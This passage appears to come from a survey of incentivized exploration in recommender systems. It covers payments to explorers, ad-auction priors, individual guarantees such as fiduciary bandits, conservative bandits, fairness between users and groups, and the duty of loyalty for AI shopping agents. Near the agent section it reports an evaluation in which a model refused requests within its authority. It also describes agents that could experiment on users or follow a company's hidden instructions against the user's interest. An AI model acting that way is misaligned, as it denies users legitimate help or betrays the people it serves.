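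If at least a fraction p of users prefer each option, total payments stay below a fixed limit however many users arrive, because the people who prefer an option eventually test it without being paid. But the limit can be enormous because it grows with e^(2/p), which is about 55 when p is 50% and about 485 million when p is 10%. A much smaller limit applies if the platform knows p or if users fall into distinct types. The result doesn't cover the running example, because B may be worthless to everybody.

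Payment may also be unnecessary in practice. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) reports that a greedy policy without payments worked well on real data, although paying users did consistently better on some artificial data.

Users also differ in how much they value money. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of a professional photographer, who is much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera at a discount. Wealthier people also tend to care less about a given sum. If each unit of money is worth r units of value to a user, that user will try B for 0.4/r. A user with an r of 2 needs only 0.2, while one with an r of ½ needs 0.8.

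Han and colleagues prove that a platform does better the more accurately it can estimate r, for example from past purchases. A platform that wants to minimize payments therefore has a reason to identify the users who need money most and pay them to explore. *Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) warns that subsidies can bias a trial "towards poorer or more adventurous participants". This bias is a problem for learning as well as fairness, because these people's experience may not match everyone else's.

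Offering everyone the same payment would at least share the gains better. A user with an r of 2 who is paid 0.4 receives a benefit of 0.8 for a loss of 0.4. With a personalized offer of 0.2, the same user is no better off than with A. Both schemes attract poorer users, but the personalized one lets the platform keep everything it saves by choosing them.

Payment removes the need for secrecy, but the platform still has to know something about how users respond to incentives. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that faces several types of user, can't tell which type has arrived, and has no prior knowledge of how any type responds to incentives. If the types can arrive in any order, the platform's regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

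### Whether paid users report honestly

*Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites studies finding that people who receive a discount or coupon tend to rate a product more highly. These inflated ratings could lead later users to the wrong option. Suppose A is worth 0.9, B turns out to be worth 0.8, and a user paid 0.4 to try B rates it 0.2 too high. B now has a rating of 1, so the next user chooses it without payment and rates it 0.8. B's average falls to 0.9, level with A. Another unpaid rating of 0.8 lowers it to 0.87, and users go back to A.

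Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that such errors correct themselves under several standard algorithms. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest average rating plus a bonus for uncertainty. The platform pays the user the difference between the top average and the chosen option's average. This payment never exceeds the bonus, which shrinks as evidence about the option accumulates, so the inflation in ratings shrinks too. Regret and total payments both grow only logarithmically with the number of users. If ratings rise by half of whatever the platform pays, the main term in the regret bound is 2.25 times as large as with honest ratings.

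The proof assumes that a small payment causes only a small bias. It doesn't cover a reviewer who praises everything to keep getting free products.

*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to catalogues too large to try every option, assuming that similar options have similar values. If d numbers describe each option, regret and total payments grow at most as T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for T users. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound for a million users is about 32,000 when d is 2 and 316,000 when d is 10. The second figure allows an average payment of about 0.3 per user when the best possible result is 1, so the guarantee means little for a catalogue with many relevant features.

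Some users may take the money without properly trying the option. Han and colleagues show that if a platform observes only how good a user's result was, not which option produced it, payment can't get users to make the choices a planner would want. This seems manageable for a navigation app, which can record which road a driver took. A streaming service can record that a film played but not whether anyone watched it. Paying for a completed trip or purchase, and never for a favourable rating, removes the most obvious reason to cheat, but it doesn't ensure that users write careful reviews.

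### Lowering the cost of accepting

A price cut can encourage users to explore, just as a payment can. *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that connects users with products or drivers. Accepting a recommendation has an opportunity cost c for the user, such as time or the price of a ride. Users can't compare all the options, so they accept a recommendation whenever they expect it to be worth at least c. They see past results but not which options produced them.

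The platform starts with one option that it knows to be worth more than c on average. It mixes recommendations for an untested option with recommendations for the best one so far. If results to date have averaged M, which is below c, the untested option's share is

λ / (2(c − M) + λ),

where λ can be at most three quarters of the gap between the known option's value and c. Once M reaches c, the platform can explore with every user at that stage.

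Dai and colleagues' platform makes no payments, but their formula suggests what a discount would achieve. If the known option is worth 0.8, results have averaged 0.5 and c is 0.6, the largest possible share is 43%. A discount of 0.05 raises it to 65%, and a discount of 0.1 raises it to 100%. If the platform doesn't know users' costs, it recommends options at random from the whole set and learns from refusals as well as results.

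### When sellers pay

Either the platform or the seller could fund such a discount, and the seller often has more to gain. In the running example, every later user will choose B if it turns out to be worth 1. A seller who knows B is worth 1 will therefore be willing to pay 0.4 for the first trial, while one who knows B is worthless can't expect any later sales. The offer is then evidence that B is good, and a user who accepts it may not be sacrificing anything. But if the seller earns more than 0.4 from the first sale, the offer is no longer evidence of quality, because sellers of worthless products would make it too.

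*Subsidizing Sequential Search* (Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier, 2026) analyses a similar market, in which sellers compete by covering some of the cost of inspecting their products. Each seller knows how likely its product is to suit the consumer. Better sellers offer at least as much as worse ones, because more of the inspections they pay for end in a sale. In the outcome Candelas and colleagues consider most plausible, consumers never inspect the worst products, sellers in the middle reveal their quality by how much they offer, and the best sellers all cover the full cost.

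Since the best sellers make identical offers, consumers can't tell them apart and inspect more products than is efficient. A platform that sells these subsidies has reason to price them low enough to encourage the extra inspections, which shift surplus from sellers to consumers and the platform. Candelas and colleagues have in mind AI shopping assistants, whose inspections have a measurable computing cost. However, the sellers in this model already know their own quality. If a restaurant doesn't know whether diners will like its food, its offer may show only that it is confident or has money to spend.

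Real advertising auctions give a platform further reasons to favour new sellers. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) studies an Android app store with more than 40 million monthly active users in a large Asian country. The store auctions one sponsored slot for each search. It multiplies each app's bid by a quality score, its estimate of the chance that a user will install the app, and shows the app with the highest result. The winning seller pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the lowest bid that would still have won.

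The store learns quality scores by Thompson sampling and gives every new ad a prior mean of 10%, far above the median new ad's actual install rate of 0.13%. New ads therefore get many trials. Over six months, 80% of them were shown at least 100 times and 20% were shown more than 1,000 times.

Rashid and colleagues simulated other priors on a week of auctions for 1,800 search terms. A prior mean of 0.2% produced the most total value, which they define as what the installs were worth to advertisers. The store's revenue was highest at 10%, the top of the range they tested. At 10%, revenue was about 32% higher than at 0.2%, and total value was about 5% lower.

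Most of the extra revenue comes from auctions that new ads don't win. Suppose an established app bids 100 and has an install rate of 2%, for a total score of 2, and its closest rival has a total score of 0.5. The established app wins and pays 0.5/0.02 = 25 per install. Then a new ad enters with a bid of 15. If its quality score is 10%, its total score of 1.5 puts it in second place and raises the established app's price to 75, although users see the same ad as before. If its quality score is 0.2%, its total score is 0.03 and the price stays at 25. If the new ad bid 25 with the 10% quality score, it would win, and users would see an app they were much less likely to install.

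The effect is strongest where one app dominates. Setting a separate prior for each search term could almost triple the store's revenue in such markets while reducing total value by less than 1%. Established apps could respond by bidding low until a new ad's score fell, but Rashid and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Even when they simulated very patient bidders, revenue at the highest prior they considered was only about 9% lower.

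Established sellers therefore pay for much of this exploration through higher prices, while new sellers pay nothing when their adverts are shown but don't lead to an install. Users probably lose little, since they can scroll past an advert, but the study's measure of total value doesn't include their satisfaction with the apps. The study does show that a platform can profit from exploring more than it needs to for learning. Rashid and colleagues suggest that regulators could require platforms to disclose enough about their priors to reveal whether the platforms set them to raise revenue.

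Public money could also fund exploration when the benefits extend beyond one platform. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a public body that covers part of a developer's trial costs. For any fixed testing plan, a larger subsidy reduces the net benefit to society because the public pays more and the chance of approval stays the same, so the subsidy is worthwhile only if it changes which trials the developer runs.

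### Whether payment makes a trial acceptable

A payment of 0.4 compensates the explorer only on average. If B is worthless, the user ends up with 0.4 instead of A's 0.9. The platform could instead promise to pay 0.8 only if B is worthless. The expected cost is the same, but the explorer ends up with either 0.8 or 1, so the platform carries most of the risk. However, users now gain by reporting a bad result, so the guarantee works better for outcomes the platform can check, such as a late arrival, than for matters of taste.

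When an option is dangerous, covering a user's average loss is not enough. If B's bad outcome is an injury worth −20, a payment of 10.4 would persuade an informed user with an r of 1, and 5.2 would persuade someone who values money twice as much. Both would face a 50% chance of injury, and the cheapest people to recruit are those who most need the money. Schiffer and Sellke point out that regulatory and ethical constraints determine whether an operator can pay for initial exploration at all.

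People accept risks for pay in many jobs, and refusing to pay explorers doesn't make the trial any safer. These are good reasons to compensate people for trials that are already safe enough to offer. But a user's acceptance of 5.2 shows how much that user needs money and is little evidence of whether the risk is reasonable. An operator should therefore decide whether it would run the trial with unpaid users before it sets a price.

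## Limiting what any one user can be made to lose

Following incentive-compatible advice is a user's best choice given what that user knows, but the system usually has more information. In the running example, it may already have recorded that A is worth 0.9 when it recommends B, which has an expected value of 0.5. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that users could naturally see such advice as a betrayal of trust, because the system has "every reason to believe" that the advice could make them worse off. They want recommenders to give each user an individual guarantee, a promise about that user's expected outcome that holds whatever happens to other users.

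### Three possible guarantees

The strictest guarantee is that the system acts as a delegate, choosing what the user would choose with all of the system's information. A delegate follows a greedy policy, always picking the option that looks best for the present user. Bahar and colleagues compare this guarantee to fiduciary duty, the legal duty of professionals such as lawyers to put a client's interests first. They accept that a weaker guarantee may not be possible in banking and health care.

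The other two guarantees only promise that users do at least as well as with the default option. Economists call an arrangement "individually rational" if nobody would be better off staying out of it. Under ex-post individual rationality, every option the system might recommend must have an expected value at least as high as the default's, given everything the system knows. Ex-ante individual rationality applies the same test to a lottery. The system can draw the recommendation at random from several options as long as

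Σ P(i) · E[value of i | system's information] ≥ E[value of default | system's information],

where P(i) is the probability of drawing option i.

Incentive compatibility averages over all the situations the user considers possible, so a good outcome if A is worth 0.3 can make up for a bad one if A is worth 0.9. An individual guarantee has to hold separately in each situation the system can tell apart.

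### What each guarantee allows

Bahar and colleagues give an example with three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 any from 0 to 20, and option 3 any from 0 to 10. The means are 15, 10 and 5, so option 1 is the default and the first user gets it. The result determines which options the system can try next.

| Value of option 1 | Probability | Delegate | Ex-post guarantee | Ex-ante guarantee |
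|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 30 | 65% | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | Option 2 | Option 2 | Option 2, or a lottery between options 2 and 3 |
| 0 to 5 | 19% | Option 2, then option 3 only if option 2 is also worth 5 or less | Options 2 and 3 | Options 2 and 3 |

Suppose option 1 turns out to be worth 8. Option 3 has a mean of only 5, so the system can't recommend it on its own. But if p is the probability of drawing option 2, the ex-ante guarantee allows any lottery with

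10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 8,

which means that p must be at least 0.6. Up to 40% of the lottery can therefore go to option 3.

A user who draws option 3 gets an expected value of 5, although the system has the information that the default is worth 8. Only the lottery as a whole meets the guarantee, and the user sees the result of the draw but not the odds. This guarantee seems a weak answer to the complaint about betrayed trust, since the system still gives some users recommendations with a lower expected value than the default. The ex-post guarantee rules out such recommendations.

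### How the algorithm explores

Another example from Bahar and colleagues shows how their algorithm works. It has four options with means of 20, 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets option 1, which turns out to be worth 6. During primary exploration, the algorithm draws from untested options, with the odds set so that each lottery is worth exactly 6 on average. It starts with options 2 and 4. Option 2 has such a high mean that a small chance of getting it makes up for a very large chance of getting option 4:

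0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.

In the example, the draw picks option 2 anyway, and it turns out to be worth only 3. The next lottery gives option 3 a 20% chance and option 4 an 80% chance. The draw picks option 3, which is worth 7.

Secondary exploration begins once the system has found something better than the default. The algorithm can now offer an even chance of option 3 (worth 7) or option 4 (worth 5 on average). It repeats this lottery until somebody draws option 4, which takes two users on average. Option 4 turns out to be worth 2, so everyone afterwards gets option 3. If primary exploration had found nothing better than the default, the algorithm would have skipped secondary exploration and given everyone option 1.

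The order of the trials matters because the system needs promising untested options to balance unpromising ones. In the example with three options, suppose again that option 1 is worth 8. If the system tries option 2 on its own first, there is a 43% chance that option 2 is worth 8 or less, in which case the system can never test option 3. Starting with the 60/40 lottery reduces the chance of this outcome to 26%, because if the lottery picks option 3, the system can still try option 2 afterward.

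With the original method, the time needed to compute the best order doubles with each additional option. In *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025) found a much faster rule for cases where the system can rank the options that look worse than the default so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given value. The system pairs any option that looks better than the default with the highest-ranked option that looks worse. They also proved that the chance of getting through all the untested options in such pairs doesn't depend on which pairs come first. If the default is worth 0 and the others have means of 2, 1, −1 and −2, that chance is 50%, not counting the extra trials that become possible after a good discovery.

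A system can also combine an individual guarantee with incentive compatibility. In a design by Bahar and colleagues, the system divides users into groups and picks one at random from each group to follow the exploring algorithm, much as in hidden persuasion. Until the system finds something better than the default, everyone else in the group gets the default, even if an untested option looks better, because the system needs that option for its lotteries. These users do no worse than they would alone, but they forgo the option that looks better for the sake of later users.

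### What the guarantees cost

With only options A and B, all three guarantees have the same effect. If A is worth 0.3, the system can recommend B, which has a higher expected value. If A is worth 0.9, any lottery that includes B is worth less, so nobody gets B. The guarantees therefore rule out the extra trials that persuasion made possible. Somebody tries B in only 50% of cases, whereas under the best persuasion policy the second user tries it in 75% of cases and the third user in the rest. Regret over a thousand users is about 25, the same as under full openness, instead of about 0.5.

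Losses can be far larger when there are many options. Bahar and colleagues constructed three examples to show how much each step towards a stricter guarantee can cost. With 100 options and values between 0 and 100, the average results over the long run are approximately:

| Stricter guarantee | Result with it | Result with the next weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante, compared with no guarantee | 1 | 63 |
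| Ex-post, compared with ex-ante | 3 | 64 |
| Delegate, compared with ex-post | 1.5 | 32.5 |

In the first example, the default is certain to be worth 1. Each of the other 99 options has slightly less than a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. Testing them all would turn up a value of 100 about 63% of the time. But each has a mean just below 1, so the guarantee forbids every trial, even though the explorer's expected loss would be almost nothing. (Persuasion fails here too, because nothing the system learns about the default could make it look worse.)

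These are worst cases. If each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the ex-ante guarantee reduces the total value by at most an eighth. Half the time, the default is worth more than 50, and the system has to stay with it, which gives an average value of 75. The other half of the time, the system can test everything, and with very many options the best is worth nearly 100. The overall average is therefore about 87.5, an eighth less than 100.

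The guarantees also leave some harms open. The delegate has to match the best option the system knows of, but the other two guarantees only have to match the default, even after the system has found something much better. Suppose the default is worth 6, the best known option is worth 16, and an untested option has a mean of 5 and a small chance of being worth 40. The ex-ante guarantee lets the system give the untested option a probability of

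(16 − 6) / (16 − 5) = 91%.

A user who draws it can expect 5, when the system could have provided 16. In Bahar and colleagues' model, one trial fully reveals an option's value, so only one user per option takes this loss. If results were noisy, many users could.

All three guarantees concern expected values, so none of them rules out a small risk of severe harm. Suppose an option has a 1% chance of causing an injury worth −20 and is otherwise worth 1. Its expected value is 0.79, so even a delegate would choose it over A if A is worth 0.3. An operator therefore needs a separate limit on how badly a trial could go.

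### Protecting the total or protecting each user

Another line of research limits exploration to protect the operator's overall results. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the requirement as

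r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(a_b) for every t,

where r(aₜ) is the value of the option that user t gets, r(a_b) is the value of the baseline option, and α is the share of value the company is willing to lose. Whatever earlier users received above the required minimum becomes a budget for exploring with later ones.

Suppose the baseline, A, is worth 0.9 per user and α is 10%. The first nine users take A and get 8.1 in total. The system can then send the tenth user to B even if B is worthless, because the rule requires only 90% of the 9 that ten users would get from A, which is 8.1. If α is only 1%, the hundredth user can still get nothing. The rule is useful for limiting the company's total loss, but it doesn't limit how much any one user can lose.

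*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) applies the minimum to every user separately. Each recommendation must be worth at least (1 − α) times the baseline, so with α at 10% nobody can get an option worth less than 0.81 when A is worth 0.9. Before recommending a new option, the algorithm calculates the lowest value the option could plausibly have given the data, and recommends it only if that value is above the minimum. This is more cautious than the test in *Fiduciary Bandits*, which applies only to the average.

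B would fail this test, because it may be worth 0. The method works where a system can make small changes, such as replacing one song in ten on a playlist. If the values of the songs add up, the listener loses at most a tenth of the playlist's value even if the new song is worthless. Moradipari and colleagues show that, with the minimum in place, regret still grows at roughly the usual √T for T users when option values follow a linear formula and the system can vary its recommendations smoothly.

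They also suggest that such a rule would keep medical experiments from harming "any single patient's health", which goes too far. The model uses the same weights for everybody and limits only the expected value of a treatment, so a patient could still react badly to a treatment that works well on average. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies such a minimum in every round, but to the mean value across a network of participants with different needs. If a change lowers the value for one of two participants by 0.4 and raises it for the other by 0.4, the mean stays the same, so the first participant's loss doesn't count under the rule.

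An operator also has to know how well the baseline performs. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) assumes that a company can estimate this from records of its existing strategy. This assumption is often reasonable for the average user but much less so for a particular person.

Allowing a small expected loss would remove much of the cost of the ex-ante guarantee. If A is worth 0.9 and each user's lottery can be worth up to 1% less than A, the probability ε of drawing B must satisfy

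0.9 − 0.4ε ≥ 0.891,

so ε can be up to 2.25%. If users accept what they draw, somebody tries B after about 44 users on average. The users who come before that trial miss a total of about 2, compared with 50 over a thousand users if nobody ever tries B. Each user gives up at most 0.009 before the draw, but the one who draws B still has an expected loss of 0.4. The tolerance limits how likely each user is to become the explorer and does nothing to reduce the explorer's loss.

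### When an agent chooses for the user

Some AI systems now choose and buy products for users. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes Amazon's "Buy for Me", which since April 2025 has let shoppers buy products from other websites without leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives.

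Incentive compatibility protects users much less when an agent makes purchases for them. A user who gets a recommendation can ignore it, so the system has to make following it worthwhile. When an agent completes the purchase, the user can decide only whether to use the agent at all. Suppose an agent could gain its users 0.2 per purchase on average, but exploring for the benefit of others lowers that gain by 0.15. Its users would still gain 0.05 on average, so they would do best to keep it, even if some purchases were much worse than what they would have picked themselves.

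Legal scholars have therefore turned to the duty of loyalty, the part of fiduciary duty that requires acting in someone else's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses the example of a doctor, whose patient is vulnerable because they lack the expertise to judge the advice. Users of an agent are in a similar position and may not even see the alternatives.

Most of this work is about commercial conflicts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales, and argues that being loyal requires more than being helpful, because an agent can complete a task and still have a conflict of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that a company can give its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

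Exploration can conflict with loyalty even when the company earns nothing from it. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a fiduciary may not put its own interests, or those of third parties, above those of the person it serves. For a user who is shown an exploratory option, later users are third parties. A company could reply that it serves all of them and that each benefits from the others' trials, but this doesn't help someone who uses the agent once.

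Using the results of one user's exploration to help other users could itself breach a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer breaches this duty by using one client's information to benefit another, even if the first client isn't harmed. They propose that companies should need a user's informed consent to use data from an agent's work for any purpose beyond that user's instructions, such as training models. Under such a rule, an agent couldn't use one customer's bad purchase to improve the next customer's choice unless the first had agreed.

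They would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. In their view, disclosing conflicts is useful but not enough, because the user may never see the options an agent rejected. They give the example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. The company could call that booking exploration, and the user would have no way to check.

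In the United States, courts probably won't impose this duty without new legislation, because Genasci Smith and colleagues expect them to find that users don't control an agent directly enough. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. It would forbid an agent to manage a user's purchases in any way that

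- benefits the agent to the user's detriment,
- causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or
- goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

A court could well decide that buying B when A is worth 0.9 breaks the second rule, since the agent can foresee an expected loss of 0.4. If so, the law would come close to requiring a delegate. Under the draft, no user consent could waive these duties, so a notice in the terms of service that the agent sometimes experiments wouldn't be enough. A specific request to try something new might be enough, because the agent would then be following the user's directions. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent acts without authorization, and it expects disputes over vague requests such as "book a good hotel in New York".

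A loyal agent can still explore when its own user gets the benefit. For someone who buys coffee every month, trying B instead of A would break even after eight more purchases. When the usual product is poor, an untested one may be the better choice. In other cases the agent can ask first, which restores the user's chance to decline. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that some agents, such as AutoGPT, already seek consent before acting. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require consent only for high-stakes actions, since asking every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. For a cheap purchase that the user can return, the ex-post guarantee seems a reasonable minimum, but an expensive or irreversible one calls for a delegate.

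It is hard to verify that an agent keeps to any of these standards. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents on 47 scenarios based on fiduciary duties. Among other failures, it found that a model was too cautious and refused requests within its authority. A single scenario is unlikely to reveal exploration, because one disappointing purchase looks the same whether the agent was experimenting or made a mistake. The draft Act would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to users on request. An auditor checking an individual guarantee would also need to know what the agent expected each option to be worth when it chose.

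## Sharing the burden among users and groups

An individual guarantee can limit what a user loses on one occasion, but small losses add up if the same person keeps exploring. Suppose 102 users face 102 new options, one per round. A is always available and worth 0.9, and each new option has the same prospects as B. In every round, the first user takes A, the second tries the new option, and the other 100 take whichever is better. As before, the second user has an expected loss of 0.4 and each later user an expected gain of 0.05.

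If everyone takes turns, each user goes first once, second once and later 100 times. In expectation, each loses 0.4 from going second and gains 5 from going later, a net gain of 4.6. If the order never changes, the user who is always second loses 40.8, while 100 others gain 5.1 each. The total gain is about 469 either way, so an operator who looks only at totals can't tell the two arrangements apart.

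A random order in each round works nearly as well as taking turns. About 37% of users would never explore and about 8% would explore three times or more. But a user would have to explore at least 12 times to lose overall, and the chance of that is tiny.

### How differences between users build up

*Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies how unequal users' results become when the same people keep coming back. In its model, every user arrives once per round. An option's value changes from round to round but stays the same within a round, like the traffic on a route over a short period or a restaurant's daily special. The system chooses an option for each user without considering who the user is, and the user can't refuse. Ben-Porat and colleagues call the largest difference between any two users' total results "envy", although users needn't know about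 the difference or mind it.

Their main example has two users and two options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 in a given round. The first user gets option 1. If it turns out to be worth at least ½, the second user gets it too, and otherwise the second user gets option 2. Option 1 is worth ¾ on average when it passes the test, so the second user can expect

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = ⅝.

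The first user can expect only ½, so the second user does better by ⅛ on average. But if option 1 is worth 0.48 and option 2 is worth 0.1, the second user does much worse than the first.

How fast envy grows depends on the order in which users arrive:

| Order of arrival | Growth of envy over T rounds | Typical gap in the example after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random in each round | About √T | 9 |
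| System nudges users who are ahead to arrive earlier | Stays below a fixed limit | 2 |
| Same user always first | In proportion to T | 125 |

With a random order, the advantages mostly cancel out. The gap after T rounds has a standard deviation of √(T/12), which is about 9 after 1,000 rounds. Each user's total is about 560 by then, so a gap of that size is less than 2% of either user's total. The gap should be smaller with more users, because only a few people explore in each round and everyone else gets the same result.

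A fixed order can arise without anybody planning it. If a navigation app explores with the first drivers of the day, it will keep testing routes on a nurse who starts work at six every morning, because she always drives before the day's traffic data come in.

A platform might influence the order through notifications. Suppose that, for any two users, the one with the higher total so far arrives first with a probability of at least (1 + δ)/2. If later arrivals do at least as well on average as earlier ones, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that expected envy never exceeds

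(N − 1) · (2 + 128 / (15 · δ · Δ)),

where N is the number of users and Δ is the smallest average advantage of arriving later, counting only the rounds in which the order matters. In the example Δ is ¼. If the user who is ahead arrives first 60% of the time, δ is 0.2 and the limit is about 173. The real gap should be far smaller. Treating it as a random walk that drifts back towards zero gives the rough figure of 2 in the table, and Ben-Porat and colleagues also suspect that their limit is too high.

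Nudging users to arrive at different times does not reduce total value, because the system recommends the same options in the same order and only changes who receives each one. A service with user accounts may not need to change arrival times. It could track each user's gains and losses, and choose who explores from among the users whose gains exceed their losses.

The researchers also tried limiting envy directly. Their algorithm gives the second user an untested option only if no possible result could push the gap above a cap C. With C set at 1, the two users together get at least 1 + 1/16 per round. They would get 1 + 1/8 with no cap and 1 if they always received the same option, so the cap preserves at least half of the benefit of exploration. Simulations suggest that a cap of 4 would preserve about 88%, but nobody has proved this. All these results cover only two users and two options.

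A strict cap on the gap between users can hurt the user who is behind. Suppose the first user is 0.95 ahead and gets 0.1 from option 1. If the second user tried option 2 and it was worthless, the gap would rise to 1.05 and exceed the cap, so the algorithm gives the second user option 1 as well. That user gets 0.1 instead of the 0.5 expected from option 2, which would probably have narrowed the gap. Changing who explores seems much better than withholding what the system has learned.

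### Benefiting without exploring

A user who always arrives late is a free rider, someone who benefits from other people's exploration without doing any. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) modeled several people who repeatedly choose among the same options, as diners do on Yelp, and get noisy results. Someone who learns only from their own results has to keep checking the options that look worse, so their regret grows at least logarithmically over time. A free rider who sees another person's results can keep total regret below a fixed limit, however much time passes.

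Free riding works only if the other person keeps testing every option, with the number of trials growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. The number required depends on the gap between the two best options, and halving that gap quadruples the number of trials. If the other person reliably chooses well, the free rider can copy their most frequent choice without seeing the results. Copying is risky if the other person does well only on average, because they may, on rare occasions, stick with a bad option for a long time.

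On a platform that pools everyone's results, almost every user is a free rider most of the time, benefiting from exploration done by others. The system decides who explores, so any unfairness comes from how it chooses, not from what free riders do.

Free riding is harder when tastes differ. Jung and colleagues assume that users give different weights to features such as decor and noise. Their method works if the free rider's taste is a weighted combination of other people's tastes and those people have all tried every option often enough. A diner who cares equally about food and quiet can combine the results of one person who cares only about food and another who cares only about quiet. If the combination needs large weights, it magnifies the random error in those results, so the others must have tried each option more often.

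The free rider also has to know what the others like and what results they got. A stranger's top rating could mean that a restaurant is lively and the stranger enjoys noise, or that it is quiet and the stranger hates noise. Without this knowledge, the free rider's regret can again grow with the logarithm of time, whatever the others do. People with common tastes can therefore benefit easily from other users' trials, while those with unusual tastes may have to do their own exploring.

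### When one group affects another

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, found that a minority can lose from sharing a system with a larger group, even though the system has more data. In their example, drivers have to cross one of two bridges whose travel times are unknown. The majority, 95% of all drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and the remaining 5% can use either.

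The system uses LinUCB, a version of the UCB algorithm for options with features, which gives a bonus to options it knows less about. When everyone uses the system, most of its data comes from the top bridge, so it sends drivers who can take either bridge to the bottom one. If only the minority used it, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, so it would send those drivers to the top one.

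If the top bridge is slightly better, the majority hurts the minority. The minority's regret grows with √T for T users, whereas it would stay below a fixed limit if the minority were alone. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority helps the minority by a similar amount. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two results, because the bridges are so similar that even data from all T users can't reliably show which is better.

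The harm in this example is very small. The bridges differ in value by 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million users. Only about 2,500 of those users have a choice, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 in total. Baek and Farias also object in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) that the example depends on the bridges becoming more alike as the number of users grows. If the bridges stay the same as more users arrive, the majority can only help the minority in the long run, apart from effects that become negligible compared with log T. The example therefore proves that extra data can hurt a group, but gives little reason to expect serious harm on a real platform.

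The effect depends on a trip over one bridge giving no information about the other. Raghavan and colleagues show that it essentially vanishes when the features of every option vary a little at random from user to user. Suppose an option's features lie halfway between those of two options that earlier users tried. The average of the two earlier results, with some random noise added, then has the same distribution as the result of a new trial. With enough varied data, a system can simulate any trial in this way, so the majority's results also provide information about the minority's options.

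Under these conditions, a greedy policy that processes its data in batches gives the minority nearly the best regret that any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority. Halving the variation in the features requires batches about four times as large.

Having many groups of users doesn't guarantee this kind of diversity. The proof assumes that the same formula, with the same weights, determines everyone's results. If a drug works differently in women and men, data from male patients won't show how it affects women, however varied those patients are.

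### Dividing the burden between groups

When a system has to explore, it may lose the least overall by putting the whole burden on one group. Suppose a poorer town and a richer town share a restaurant on the road between them. This restaurant is worthless, but nobody knows that yet. Each town also has its own restaurant, worth 0.5 in the poorer town and 0.7 in the richer one. A diner who tries the shared restaurant gives up 0.5 if they come from the poorer town and 0.7 if they come from the richer one, so a system that minimizes total regret sends only diners from the poorer town.

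Baek and Farias proved that, under every policy with the lowest possible total regret in the long run, a group gains nothing from sharing data with the others if its best option is worse than every other group's. Its regret grows as fast as it would if the group used the system alone.

A standard UCB algorithm leaves most of the exploration to diners from the poorer town, even though nobody designed it to. It sends a diner to the shared restaurant only when its optimistic estimate of that restaurant exceeds the value of the diner's local one. The estimate rises slowly while nobody goes there. When it passes 0.5, the value of the poorer town's local restaurant, a diner from that town tries the shared one, and the result lowers the estimate again. The estimate almost never reaches 0.7, the value of the richer town's local restaurant, so diners from that town stop exploring early on.

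To find a fairer division, Baek and Farias use a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining problems. Each group's gain is the amount by which its regret falls compared with learning on its own. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes

Σ log(gain of group g),

which is the same as maximizing the product of the gains. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule avoids that outcome whenever it can. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

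- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
- Groups in identical positions gain the same amount.
- The units in which anyone measures a group's gain make no difference.
- Removing outcomes that the rule wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

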